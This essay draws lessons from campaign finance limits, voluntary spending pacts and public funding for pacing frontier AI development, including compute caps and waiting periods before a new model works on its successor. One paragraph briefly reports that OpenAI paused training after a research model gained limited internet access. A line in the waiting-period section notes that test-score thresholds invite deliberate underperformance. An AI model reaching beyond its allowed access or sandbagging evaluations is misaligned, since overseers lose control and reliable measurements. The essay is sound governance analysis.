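Evidence from Canada's federal elections supports the same conclusion. Spending limits there vary with the number and density of voters in a district. Milligan and Rekkas (2008), in *Campaign spending limits, incumbent spending, and election outcomes*, used data from the 1997 and 2000 elections, as *Campaign spending affects electoral outcomes* (2009) reports. They found that the limits mostly held back incumbents. Districts with higher limits had fewer candidates, wider winning margins and lower turnout. The comparison is weaker than Brazil's, because districts with different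 limits also differ in size and density, which may themselves affect elections.

### Do limits protect incumbents?

A common objection is that politicians write spending limits to protect themselves. Voters already know the person in office, so a challenger needs more money to catch up. *Campaign Spending, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Campaign Finance Restrictions in Judicial Elections* (2011) supports part of this argument with data from U.S. state high court elections between 1990 and 2004. Each extra dollar won fewer votes than the last for both sides, but the decline was slower for challengers. The study concludes that restrictions hurt challengers more.

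The Brazilian draft also found that an extra 1 percent of spending raised a challenger's vote share by 0.74 percent and an incumbent's by 0.64 percent. But incumbents raised money more easily and so reached the limit more often, which outweighed the challengers' greater gain from extra spending.

But the American restrictions were mainly limits on contributions, which hurt candidates who depend on a few large donors, as many challengers do. The American study is therefore better evidence about contribution limits than about the spending limits in Britain, Brazil and Canada.

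Lower spending limits can also hurt incumbents by drawing in new candidates. Using a model, Avis and colleagues estimate that if a limit fell from R$100,000 to R$50,000, the average incumbent would lose 6 percentage points of the vote, but only 3 if no new candidates could enter. With a limit of R$25,000, the loss would be 14 points, more than half of it due to new candidates.

The spending limit in French departmental elections was too loose to matter. Broberg, Pons and Tricaud (2022), in *The Impact of Campaign Finance Rules on Candidate Selection and Electoral Outcomes*, compared districts just above and just below 9,000 inhabitants. Above that line, candidates for departmental councils face a spending limit and can reclaim part of their costs from the state. Incumbents above the line were 14.5 percentage points less likely to win re-election than those below it. But in 1992 and 1994,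 when the limit applied and the refunds had not yet begun, being above the line made no difference to the results. Few candidates spent close to the limit, so it could not help or harm incumbents.

These findings make it unlikely that moderate spending limits generally protect incumbents, but they are much weaker evidence about very low limits. The Brazilian study compares a limit of R$108,039 with one of R$133,700, and British constituencies have all had some limit since 1885. No study here tests a limit so low that an unknown candidate could not become known, and a limit that low probably would protect incumbents. The studies also measure only the spending that candidates reported. Brazilian candidates under the lower limit used Facebook more, so some of their effort had moved to activity that the limit did not count.

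### What to count in AI

Spending is a workable measure of campaigning because most campaign activities cost money and leave receipts. Even so, Fouirnaies warns that auditors can check the price of an advertisement but can hardly verify how many hours a paid campaigner worked. Spending would be a poor measure for AI because developers spend much of their money on serving customers, so a regulator would have to limit something more closely tied to the danger.

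The following table compares four possible measures. The ratings are inferences from how each one works.

| What to limit | How well outsiders could measure it | How closely it tracks the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | Fairly well, from chips, running time and electricity | Loosely, because better methods get more out of the same computing power |
| Time between models | Well, once the rule defines a new model | Moderately, because one step can be much larger than another |
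| Release dates | Very well, because releases are public | Closely for misuse by customers, poorly for dangers inside the company |
| Use of AI in AI research | Badly, because only the company's own records show it | Closely for recursive self-improvement |

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the most developed of these measures. A company that runs 20,000 chips for 58 days, with each chip doing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, uses about 10²⁶ calculations. Inspectors could check that figure fairly well against chip purchases and electricity bills. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold triggers extra duties but does not cap the size of the model.

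A fixed limit on compute loosens as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, then after two years the limit would allow models that would have needed nine times the permitted amount when lawmakers set it. Parliament faced a similar problem when trains and cars made rural campaigns cheaper, but it had decades to respond. An AI law would need a way to lower the limit without a new act each time. A developer could also keep training runs small and use its computing power elsewhere, for instance to have a model work longer on each problem.

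A limit on release dates would not cover what a company does with a model before releasing it. British limits on candidates' spending have a similar gap because they apply only from the day the election is called, so a party can hand out leaflets a year earlier without using up any of a candidate's allowance.

A minimum time between models covers more than a limit on releases, because it can also apply to models the company doesn't release. But the rule has to define what counts as a new model, since developers update their models constantly. If only large jumps in ability count, a company can avoid the limit by making several smaller improvements, but if every update counts, the rule also delays repairs and safety fixes.

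A direct limit on the use of AI in research is hard to check and the hardest to write. A regulator would have to decide whether the limit applies when a model suggests one line of training code, runs an experiment that a person designed, or chooses which experiment to run. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal on similar grounds, finding its measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessment bodies much less developed than the rest. Signatories of a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September asked developers for a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Third parties can verify such a framework only if these questions are settled first.

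### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei's proposals have moved from testing towards limits on speed. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published at the same time, argued that laws that only require companies to describe their safety practices were no longer enough.

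In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further. Besides the wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model works on its successor, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

The wait is a clever choice of what to limit because a regulator does not have to measure how much of a company's research its models do. The regulator needs to know only when the model was finished and whether researchers have access to it. The company would still have to keep honest records, but a ban on access is much easier to check than the share of research done by models.

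The effect of waiting to use a new model for research depends on how much the model speeds up that research. Suppose the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, and the next model needs more work than the old one can do during the wait. Each day of waiting produces one day of old-speed research, which the new model would have done in 1/s days. The delay to the next model is therefore the length of the wait multiplied by (1 − 1/s).

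| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The first column of delays corresponds to the 14 days that Anthropic already waits. At a small speed-up, even a 90-day wait has little effect. The effect grows as models become more useful for research, which is when recursive self-improvement becomes more worrying, so this limit partly adjusts itself. A compute ceiling instead loosens as methods improve.

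Even so, a 90-day wait can't delay any generation of models by more than 90 days. If a developer needs a year to build each model, the wait adds at most a quarter to that time. Like any slowdown, it also helps only if someone uses the time well, for instance by having people who can stop the new model test it.

How well the rule works will probably depend on how it defines "much stronger." A threshold based on test scores would give developers a reason to score badly, or to split one large advance into pieces that each fall below it. A threshold based on compute would miss advances that come from better methods. An evaluator inside the company could judge each case, but this would make the rule less predictable.

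### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). His concern is reasonable, since Anthropic would benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

The charge applies more to the plan's testing and paperwork than to its waiting period. Outside tests and resident evaluators cost money, and a smaller company would not pay proportionally less for them. If they cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 10 percent for one earning $500 million. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would exempt most small companies, but not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

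The wait probably delays the leader more. If its new model triples the speed of research while a rival's model speeds it up by only a fifth, a 90-day wait delays the leader by 60 days and the rival by 15. A limit that the leader supports can therefore still narrow its lead, which is an exception to the rough check suggested earlier. The advantage to rivals would shrink if the leader's model were on sale and the law let rivals use it in their own research without waiting, because they would then gain speed from a model they did not have to build.

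The campaign record also suggests that a limit should be judged by whom it holds back. Britain's two main parties capped their own candidates' spending in 1883, and Fouirnaies's estimates suggest that tighter limits have, if anything, reduced sitting members' votes. Politicians had their own reasons for wanting cheaper elections, and AI companies may likewise want relief from the race, but these motives don't show whether a limit is good. To answer Sacks, the plan's supporters would have to show which companies each rule would slow, and by how much.

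### Tying the limit to past spending

Setting a ceiling from scratch is hard, so a legislature might follow Brazil and base it on past behaviour. Whether this would keep the leading companies ahead depends on whose past behaviour the rule uses.

Brazil based each town's spending limit on the highest spender there and applied it to every candidate. A challenger who had spent almost nothing in 2012 could spend as much in 2016 as the mayor. The rule favoured expensive towns, where the limits stayed high, but within a town it did not lock in anyone's advantage.

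A limit based on each company's own past use would preserve the leader's relative advantage. Suppose three developers used 100, 50 and 10 units of computing power on their largest training runs last year. If each may now use 70 percent of its own figure, their limits are 70, 35 and 7. Total use falls by 30 percent, but the leader still has twice as much as the second company and ten times as much as the third. A newcomer with no past use would get nothing.

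Under Brazil's approach, all three would have a ceiling of 70. The leader would have to cut back, while its rivals could catch up if they had the money. If both did, total use would rise from 160 to 210, and more companies would be working at the ceiling. The comparison with elections fails here because extra candidates give voters more choice, while extra developers at the frontier mean more places where a catastrophe could start. A common ceiling on each company can give a regulator both less computing and an open market only if it is low enough to reduce total use even when every company reaches it.

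Brazil's minimum spending cap of R$100,000 suggests a compromise. Suppose three developers have been using 100, 50 and 10 units. Each could be capped at 70 percent of its past use or 20 units, whichever was higher, and a newcomer could also use up to 20. The three caps would be 70, 35 and 20, so the total would fall from 160 to 125 even if the smallest company doubled its use. The leaders would keep most of their advantage, though, and a fourth and fifth company could bring the total back up.

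If the regulator reset the ceiling each year to 70 percent of the previous year's highest figure, and the leader always used its full allowance, the ceiling would fall to about a third of the original after three years. That may be far tighter than anyone intended. Legislatures can also raise limits, as Britain did for its parties in 2023.

The Brazilian rule worked partly because candidates in 2012 did not know that their spending would set a limit four years later. AI companies follow proposed legislation closely. If they expected the computing power they used next year to determine their limit, each would have a reason to train the largest model it could before the rule took effect. The limit would then speed up the race it was supposed to slow. A legislature could avoid this by basing the limit on a year that ended before anyone proposed the rule.

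## Getting rivals to promise restraint

Competitors can agree on a limit themselves instead of waiting for a legislature to set one. American candidates who want a cap on spending have little choice but to do this, since the Supreme Court doesn't allow compulsory caps. Even so, few make such deals. Nagle (2001), in *Voluntary Campaign Finance Reform*, describes pacts in three US Senate races between 1996 and 2000, and notes that for each of these there were more than thirty races without a pact.

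Two of the best-documented pacts come from Massachusetts. The first, in 1996, collapsed before the vote. The second, in 2012, lasted until election day.

### Weld and Kerry, 1996

In 1996 Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, ran against William Weld, the state's Republican governor. Both men were wealthy, and Kerry had married into a fortune of $760 million the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bluebloods Kerry, Weld Seek to Define Their Dissimilarities*. After months of haggling they announced a pact in August. The Harvard Crimson's *Weld, Kerry Cap Spending* gives the main terms:

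- Each candidate could spend $6.9 million from 1 July on, and at most $5 million of it on advertising.
- Each could put in no more than $500,000 of personal money, counting loans as well as gifts.
- If an outside group spent money on the race, the pact lowered one candidate's limit by that amount or, once the limit had been reached, let the other candidate spend more.

The Crimson described the contract as enforceable in court.

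By early October, Weld had closed a double-digit gap with a summer of hard-edged television advertising, and the polls were tied. Kerry still had millions to spend, but the Los Angeles Times reported that Weld was believed to have used up much of his budget.

Kerry and Weld then quarreled over the fee kept by agencies that buy airtime for campaigns, normally 15 percent. According to Nagle, Kerry held that the $5 million included this standard fee, which left $4.25 million for advertisements. Weld, who had negotiated a fee at half the standard rate, disagreed. Their readings differed by at most $750,000, or 11 percent of the overall limit. When Weld kept buying advertisements, Kerry treated the pact as broken and borrowed $400,000 against his house. Weld asked a federal court to stop Kerry from spending the loan, because he had already used his $500,000 of personal money, but the suit failed.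 Cox (1996) reported for NPR in *Kerry-Weld* that the voluntary caps no longer applied by late October.

Who broke the pact first is still disputed. Kerry's side was complaining about Weld's advertising a week before the Boston Globe reported that the deal had broken down over the fee and the loan, but whether that advertising was a breach depends on how one reads the fee clause. Kerry's breach of the personal limit is much clearer, unless Weld had already ended the deal. A Boston Globe column, quoted in *While on the subject of Kerry…* (2003), says that he put in $1.7 million, $1.2 million over the limit. A hostile opinion piece in the Washington Times (2004) says that the money came from his wife and that Kerry excused it as a loan, but the limit covered loans, according to the Crimson's account of the terms.

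Kerry won with 52 percent of the vote. The Washington Times puts total spending at $12.6 million for Kerry and $8 million for Weld, although these figures may include money spent before 1 July.

The reported terms contain no fixed penalty for a candidate who overspent. A candidate who suspected the other of cheating could go to court, which was too slow, or abandon the deal. The pact's terms on outside groups, which set the adjustment in advance, worked better.

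A pact in New York four years later had a remedy between these extremes. If one side broke the agreement, the other could respond in proportion. Hillary Clinton and Rick Lazio agreed not to pay for Senate campaign advertisements with soft money, and they asked more than two dozen named groups to stay out. Lazio had wanted two senators to settle disputes, but Clinton insisted that the public could judge. Several of the groups refused at first, but all of them complied in the end. The candidates argued briefly over a Republican Party advertisement for Lazio, but the pact survived. Critics said both sides used soft money for consultants and other expenses, which freed their regular funds for television.

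### The People's Pledge, 2012

By 2012 candidates also had to deal with super PACs and other outside groups, which a promise between two candidates could not bind. But in January of that year Scott Brown, the Republican senator for Massachusetts, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, found a way to deter these groups and called it the People's Pledge.

Blue Mass Group (2012), a political blog, published the full text of the pledge. If an outside group ran an advertisement that supported a candidate or attacked the opponent, the campaign it helped had to pay half the advertisement's cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. The campaign had to pay within three days of learning the advertisement's cost, duration and buyer. The pledge covered television, radio and the internet, and it counted political parties as outside groups. In a joint letter, the candidates warned the groups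 that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help." They also asked television and radio stations to refuse the groups' advertisements, but no Boston station had agreed when *Mass. Senate Race To Block Third-Party Political Ads* (Brady-Myerov, 2012) was published.

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had already spent $1.8 million on a campaign against Brown. Brady-Myerov explained that under the pledge, a second campaign of the same size would have cost Warren $900,000.

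Whether a penalty of half the cost is enough depends on how much more groups pay for airtime than candidates do. If a group spends $1 million attacking Brown and pays the same rates as Warren would, she gets $1 million worth of advertising and loses $500,000, so she still gains. If the group pays double her rates, she gets only what she could have bought for $500,000, and she gains nothing. The second case is realistic because federal law requires stations to charge candidates, but not groups, their lowest rates in the last 60 days before a general election. A penalty of the full cost, which three Democrats running for governor of Rhode Island adopted in 2014, removes the gain even when the rates are the same.

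Sitaraman (2016), a law professor who was Warren's policy director when the campaigns wrote the pledge, calls such deals self-enforcing contracts. Nobody had to sue, because each campaign paid from its own account and the press would notice if it didn't. The campaigns themselves watched for advertisements and checked that the payments were made (Fandos, *Warren, Brown Sign Pledge to Regulate Third-Party Advertisements*).

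The first test came in March, when two groups bought advertisements that helped Brown. Bierman (2012), in *Warren, Brown's pledge on third-party ads holds*, reports that Brown quickly agreed to send $1,000 and $34,545 to an autism charity, which implies that the groups had spent about $2,000 and $69,000. The sums were small for a campaign with millions in the bank, but paying them removed most of the doubt about whether the candidates would comply. The deal stayed in force after these payments, whereas a breach had ended the 1996 deal.

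The penalty can also be abused. Wachob warned in *The People's Pledge Gimmick* (2015) that a group could pretend to support a candidate in order to drain the campaign's money. The paper was published by the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes most campaign finance limits. Something similar had happened in Arizona in 2008, when a gay rights organisation sent an email "supporting" a socially conservative candidate. The email angered the candidate's own supporters and, under the state's rules at the time, brought the opponent extra public money. Under the People's Pledge, a saboteur would have to spend $2 to cost its victim $1, so the trick would be worthwhile only if the advertisement itself also hurt the candidate.

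### How much the pledge achieved

The advocacy group Common Cause compared the race with three other competitive Senate races in 2012. Its *A Plea for A Pledge* (2013) gives the main results, and the Valley Advocate (2013) lists the figures for each state.

| Senate race | Outside groups' share of spending | Money from undisclosed donors |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts (pledge) | 9% | $3.3 million |
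| Ohio | 47% | $14.1 million |
| Virginia | 62% | $19.8 million |
| Wisconsin | 64% | $13.6 million |

*Group's study backs pact that limited outside political spending* (Miller, 2013) reports that no outside group ran a television advertisement in the Massachusetts race after the candidates signed the pact. There, 36 percent of the television advertisements were negative, compared with an average of 84 percent in the other three states.

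This comparison is weak evidence of how much the pledge reduced outside spending. Common Cause chose the three other races, and it published the results while urging the candidates in the next Massachusetts Senate race to sign a pledge. Both Massachusetts candidates also raised unusually large sums, which makes the outside share look small. Outside groups spent about $45 million per race in the other three states. If they had spent that much in Massachusetts, where the candidates spent $82 million, their share would have been about 35 percent. On this rough estimate, nearly half of the gap between 9 and 57 percent reflects the candidates' heavy spending rather than lower outside spending. The remaining gap is still large, and the sudden halt in television advertising is hard to explain without the pledge.

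Outside groups still spent $8 million on the race. Party officials told Bierman that groups had spent about $4.6 million on attacks before the pledge, so perhaps $3.4 million was spent later or on activities the pledge did not cover, such as direct mail, phone banks and get-out-the-vote drives. The head of Crossroads GPS, a Republican group that had attacked Warren, said the pledge left large loopholes that the Teamsters, a labour union, could use.

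The election also became the most expensive Senate race up to then. The pledge limited who could advertise but not how much the candidates could spend, and donors who wanted to pay for television advertising had to give to the campaigns. It failed to slow the spending race. It probably did make candidates answer for their own attacks, although Roll Call's *Massachusetts Senate Victor Likely to Claim Edge From People’s Pledge* found plenty of negative advertisements on the air by October.

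Opponents also object to the pledge's aim. Wachob argues that it gives candidates a monopoly on speech about themselves and leaves voters with less information. The Brennan Center, which generally supports campaign finance limits, published a similar complaint about the part of the Clinton-Lazio deal that asked independent groups to keep quiet.

### Why rivals sign, and why they refuse

If outside groups are ready to spend $10 million for one candidate and $4 million for the other, a ban on this spending takes away the first candidate's $6 million advantage, so that candidate will refuse to sign. Two candidates sign when they expect roughly equal help, or when each believes the other would get more.

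There were grounds for both beliefs in 2012. Outside groups had spent about $3 million against Brown and $1.6 million against Warren before the pledge, and Brown's aides thought the attacks were ruining his image. Warren's side knew that Republican groups were outspending Democratic ones three to one in Senate races nationally, and it feared heavy attacks before voters got to know her. Both candidates also had enough money to advertise heavily without outside help. The political analysts Bierman consulted gave this as the main reason so few others copied the deal.

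In 2013 Edward Markey, a Democrat with nearly four decades in Congress, proposed a pledge to Gabriel Gomez, his Republican opponent for the state's other Senate seat. Markey had already agreed to a stricter one, which also covered mail, with his rival in the Democratic primary. Gomez refused, saying Markey could make the promise only because he had a large campaign fund. Refusing may have been a miscalculation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race* counted about $4.5 million from outside groups for Markey or against Gomez, and about $1.4 million for Gomez or against Markey. But Gomez had also seen Brown lose after agreeing to the 2012 pledge, and GBH (2013), a Boston broadcaster, reported the view that the pledge might have caused Brown's defeat.

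Brown himself refused to sign a pledge in 2014, when he ran for the Senate in New Hampshire and the Democratic incumbent, Jeanne Shaheen, pressed him to. That year WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* reported that candidates often proposed a pledge to embarrass an opponent. In Alaska the Republican challenger left one at the incumbent's campaign office without any negotiation. Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014) counted proposals in 18 races, up from two in 2012. Wachob found that as of 2015 the Brown-Warren race was the only general election for Congress in which both candidates had accepted the People's Pledge, which excludes older pacts such as Weld and Kerry's.

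The most recent refusal came in March 2026. Brad Lander, who was running against Representative Dan Goldman in a Democratic primary in New York, proposed a version in which a campaign would pay 50 percent of the cost of a PAC's advertisement, or 75 percent if a super PAC funded by undisclosed donors ran it. Goldman instead offered, according to The American Prospect, to stop all negative messages and publicly denounce super PAC spending, neither of which put campaign money at risk.

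Nagle also concludes from the earlier pacts that the terms must be precise. The 1996 dispute over the agency fee shows why. The television pledge also had the advantage that breaches were public. Campaigns could hardly miss an advertisement broadcast to the whole state, and they could estimate its cost.

Promises with no penalty for breaking them have a poor record. In 1998 a White House committee asked broadcasters to give candidates five minutes of airtime a night in the month before an election. Only 93 of about 1,300 television stations agreed, and a study after the 2000 election found that none of the networks had provided the full five minutes.

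### Promises in the AI race

Some of the best-known promises in AI came from one company acting alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November, the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

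One-sided promises in politics have usually been short-lived too. In 1997 the Democratic National Committee stopped taking soft money donations above $100,000, but it dropped the limit in less than two years. Senator Russell Feingold of Wisconsin refused his party's soft money in 1998 while his opponent accepted it, and he won narrowly. But Feingold was famous for wanting to reform campaign finance, so the refusal was part of his appeal to voters. An AI company can gain in a similar way if customers or researchers choose it for its caution. But that gain has to outweigh the time lost to rivals, and it probably won't for a company that expects a small lead to grow.

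A company can also make its promise depend on what others do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out its safety rules, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause before 2026.

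Such clauses make it less risky to promise restraint, and they give rivals less reason to cut corners because any advantage wouldn't last. Their weakness is that each company decides for itself whether the other has broken the norm. If one developer wrongly concludes that a rival has released a dangerous model without proper safeguards, it may loosen its own. That is a real breach, so the rival's clause now applies too. Something similar happened in October 1996, when Kerry and Weld could each point to the other's spending to justify more of his own. An outside referee could break the cycle by deciding when a clause applies.

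The People's Pledge suggests another design, in which a breach costs money and the promise stays in force. Two developers could agree to wait 60 days before using a new model in their research, and to pay $20 million to a safety fund for each day they start early. If the new model tripled the speed of research, starting ten days early would bring the next model forward by about seven days and cost $200 million. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year earns about $137 million a day. If reaching the next model a day sooner were worth a tenth of that, the company would gain about $90 million by cheating, less than half the fine. No such fine would deter a company that thought the first to arrive would win everything.

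The larger obstacle is detecting a breach. Rivals can't see one inside a company the way Warren's staff could see an advertisement on television, so the penalty can't be automatic unless an insider reports the breach.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) was partly a response to this problem. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted companies and governments to be able to make credible commitments to slow down, though the letter itself did not commit any company to do so.

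The companies' leaders have offered mainly endorsements. Besides Altman and Musk, Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, Axios reported in December. Their support helps, since a leader who has praised restraint will find it harder to lobby against it. But these endorsements resemble Goldman's offer to denounce super PACs more than the contract Brown and Warren signed, because they carry no penalty if the slowdown never happens. A company that is behind could also answer Anthropic as Gomez answered Markey, by pointing to Anthropic's lead.

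OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop for a short time without waiting for its rivals. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In August it had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding good results. The September pause was a response to a specific fault rather than part of an agreement with rivals, and OpenAI resumed once it had tightened its controls. The episode is good evidence that a frontier developer can withstand a pause of under two weeks, but little evidence about whether it would accept one of several months because a competitor had agreed to do the same.

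### What competition law allows

Antitrust law did not limit what Brown and Warren could agree about advertising, because it governs trade and they were not selling anything. Two AI developers that signed the contract imagined above would be rivals agreeing to develop their products more slowly and to fine whoever competed too hard, which competition authorities would normally call a cartel.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal without asking about their purpose. They judge others by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Safety alone does not justify an agreement under either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association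 defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful.

Authorities have also pursued companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled. The European Union's competition rules prohibit agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

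Delay harmed the public in the car cases, whereas slowing AI would be meant to protect it. A court might accept a narrow agreement on that ground, such as a shared testing standard that makes customers more willing to buy. A promise to delay the next model is much harder to defend because its whole purpose is to reduce competition on speed. The European rules allow exemptions only if the agreement brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

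Each company can still legally slow down on its own, even if it hopes that others will follow, but it has to be careful how it announces this. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted it. A chief executive who says in general terms that a pause would be good runs little legal risk, but publishing a date, a length and a condition that a named competitor must meet would be riskier.

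Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law that restrains all of them. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from lobbying together, even when the law they want would hurt competition. This may be one reason AI executives have endorsed legislation more readily than they have proposed agreements to each other.

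A government that wanted a voluntary pact sooner could reduce the companies' antitrust risk. The Justice Department will tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, although its answer does not bind courts, private plaintiffs or foreign authorities. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join agreements that the government sponsors. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Congress wrote that power to increase production, so it is poorly suited to a slowdown, and a new exemption would probably be safer. Under any of these options, the agreement would cover only the companies that chose to join, and the government would still need to give the others a reason to sign.

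## Rewarding those who accept a limit

Since 1976 the US government has offered presidential candidates money in return for accepting a spending limit. Through 2004, every major-party nominee took the offer for the general election. One declined it in 2008, and none has accepted it since.

### The presidential bargain

Congress built the public funding system in the 1970s, mostly after the Watergate scandal. Under the terms in the FEC's *Public funding of presidential elections*, a major-party nominee can receive $20 million, adjusted for inflation, for the general election. In return, the nominee must refuse private contributions to the campaign and spend no more than the grant, apart from $50,000 of personal money. The FEC audits every campaign that takes part and can demand repayment. Each nominee received $21.8 million in 1976, and by 2008 the grant had grown to $84.1 million.

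In the primaries, when candidates compete for their party's nomination, the government instead matches the first $250 of each person's contribution. To qualify, a candidate must raise more than $5,000 in each of at least 20 states. Candidates who take the match accept a national spending limit and a separate limit in each state.

Taxpayers provide the money by ticking a box on their tax return, which sends $3 of the tax they already owe to the fund. Filers ticked the box on 27.5 percent of returns for 1976 but on about 11 percent three decades later, according to *Presidential Campaign Finance*.

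A nominee who accepted the spending limit got guaranteed money and two months free of fundraising. The limit never covered all spending, since the parties spent soft money on top of it until 2002.

### Why candidates left

Candidates abandoned public funding in the primaries first. Magleby (2011), in *Adaptation and Innovation in the Financing of the 2008 Elections*, names only John Connally, Steve Forbes and George W. Bush as major contenders who refused matching funds between 1976 and 2000. In 1996 Bob Dole, the eventual Republican nominee, reached the spending limit months before the summer convention. Time's *Campaign Financing* says this prompted Bush to refuse matching funds in 2000, when he won the nomination and the presidency without them.

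By 2004 the limit was far below what a strong candidate could raise. Bush and his Democratic opponent, John Kerry, each raised about $250 million before their conventions, when accepting the match would have limited each to $37 million, according to the Brookings Institution's *Money in the 2008 Elections*. Congress had also accidentally made the match less valuable. The 2002 law that banned soft money doubled the most a person could give a candidate to $2,000, but the government still matched only the first $250. The match on a maximum contribution therefore fell from a quarter of the contribution to an eighth. Once some candidates had left the system, those who stayed risked being outspent, and by 2008 accepting the match looked weak.

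Both nominees still took the general-election grant in 2004, but Kerry regretted the limit. That August the group Swift Boat Veterans for Truth attacked his war record on television, and he was slow to answer because he was saving money for the final months. In 2007 Kerry told the Center for Public Integrity that candidates would abandon the system unless Congress reformed it, according to the Center's *Public financing system's 150 million death knells* (2008).

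In November 2007, Barack Obama promised in a questionnaire that, if nominated, he would "aggressively pursue an agreement" with his Republican opponent to keep the election publicly financed. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama sets his own terms for the race* reported that lawyers for Obama and the Republican, John McCain, met in June 2008 but did not agree on terms. Obama then declined the public grant, calling the system broken. McCain accepted it and accused him of breaking his word.

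Obama raised $745.7 million over the whole campaign, according to the FEC's *2008 presidential receipts nearly double 2004 totals* (2009). McCain received the $84.1 million grant for the general election and raised another $46.4 million for legal and accounting costs, which the limit did not cover.

In 2024 Congress moved $400 million out of the fund, including $320 million for the Secret Service. The FEC's *Status of the Presidential Election Campaign Fund* (2026) gives a balance of $21.1 million on January 31, 2026. The 2024 grant was $123.5 million for each nominee, so that balance would cover about a sixth of one grant.

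### The break-even condition

A candidate gains by accepting a grant when

G + T + C > P + R

G is the grant, T is the value of the fundraising time it saves, and C is the credit voters give the candidate for accepting the limit. P is the private money the candidate gives up, and R is the expected loss from being held to the limit if the rival declines.

Obama had raised $229 million for the general election by October 15, 2008, including $41.9 million he had collected earlier, according to the Brookings Institution's *Campaign Effects in the 2008 Election* (2008). CBS News reported another $104 million in the weeks around election day, so $229 million is a low estimate of P. The amount McCain would have raised privately is a guess, because he never had to raise it. He collected about $120 million between the end of April and the end of August. At that pace, he would have raised about $65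 million from September 1 to election day.

| | Obama | McCain |
|---|---|---|
| Grant (G) | $84 million | $84 million |
| Private money given up (P) | at least $229 million | about $65 million |
| Gain or loss from accepting, before T, C and R | −$145 million | +$19 million |

The other factors were too small to change Obama's decision. If he had spent a fifth of his donations on fundraising, he would still have kept $183 million, more than twice the grant. Magleby finds that going back on his pledge did not reduce his public support. Nor was he responding to a refusal by his rival, since McCain accepted the grant.

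McCain's side ended up $150 million behind Obama's, counting both national parties. Declining the grant would probably not have helped him, because on this estimate he would have had less money. The limit mainly restrained a candidate who could not have spent much more without it.

P changed the most. Between 1976 and 2008 the grant rose by about 4.3 percent a year, while the internet let candidates raise money much faster. In the 2004 primaries Bush and Kerry each raised about $78 million in contributions of $200 or less. Obama raised $217 million in contributions that size in the 2008 primaries, and most of those donors had given so much less than the legal maximum that he could ask them again. He raised $150 million in September 2008.

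The Brookings commentary, written before the general election, predicted that Obama would gain more control over his money but not much more of it. Parties can spend unlimited sums independently of their nominee, so McCain and the Republican National Committee might together have reached $300 million. The final spending gap suggests that Obama gained money as well. But the point about control is sound, since one of McCain's staff complained that joint advertising with the party had to promote all its candidates when the Republican name was unpopular. A candidate who accepts a limit can therefore lose control over advertising as well as money.

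### City and state programmes

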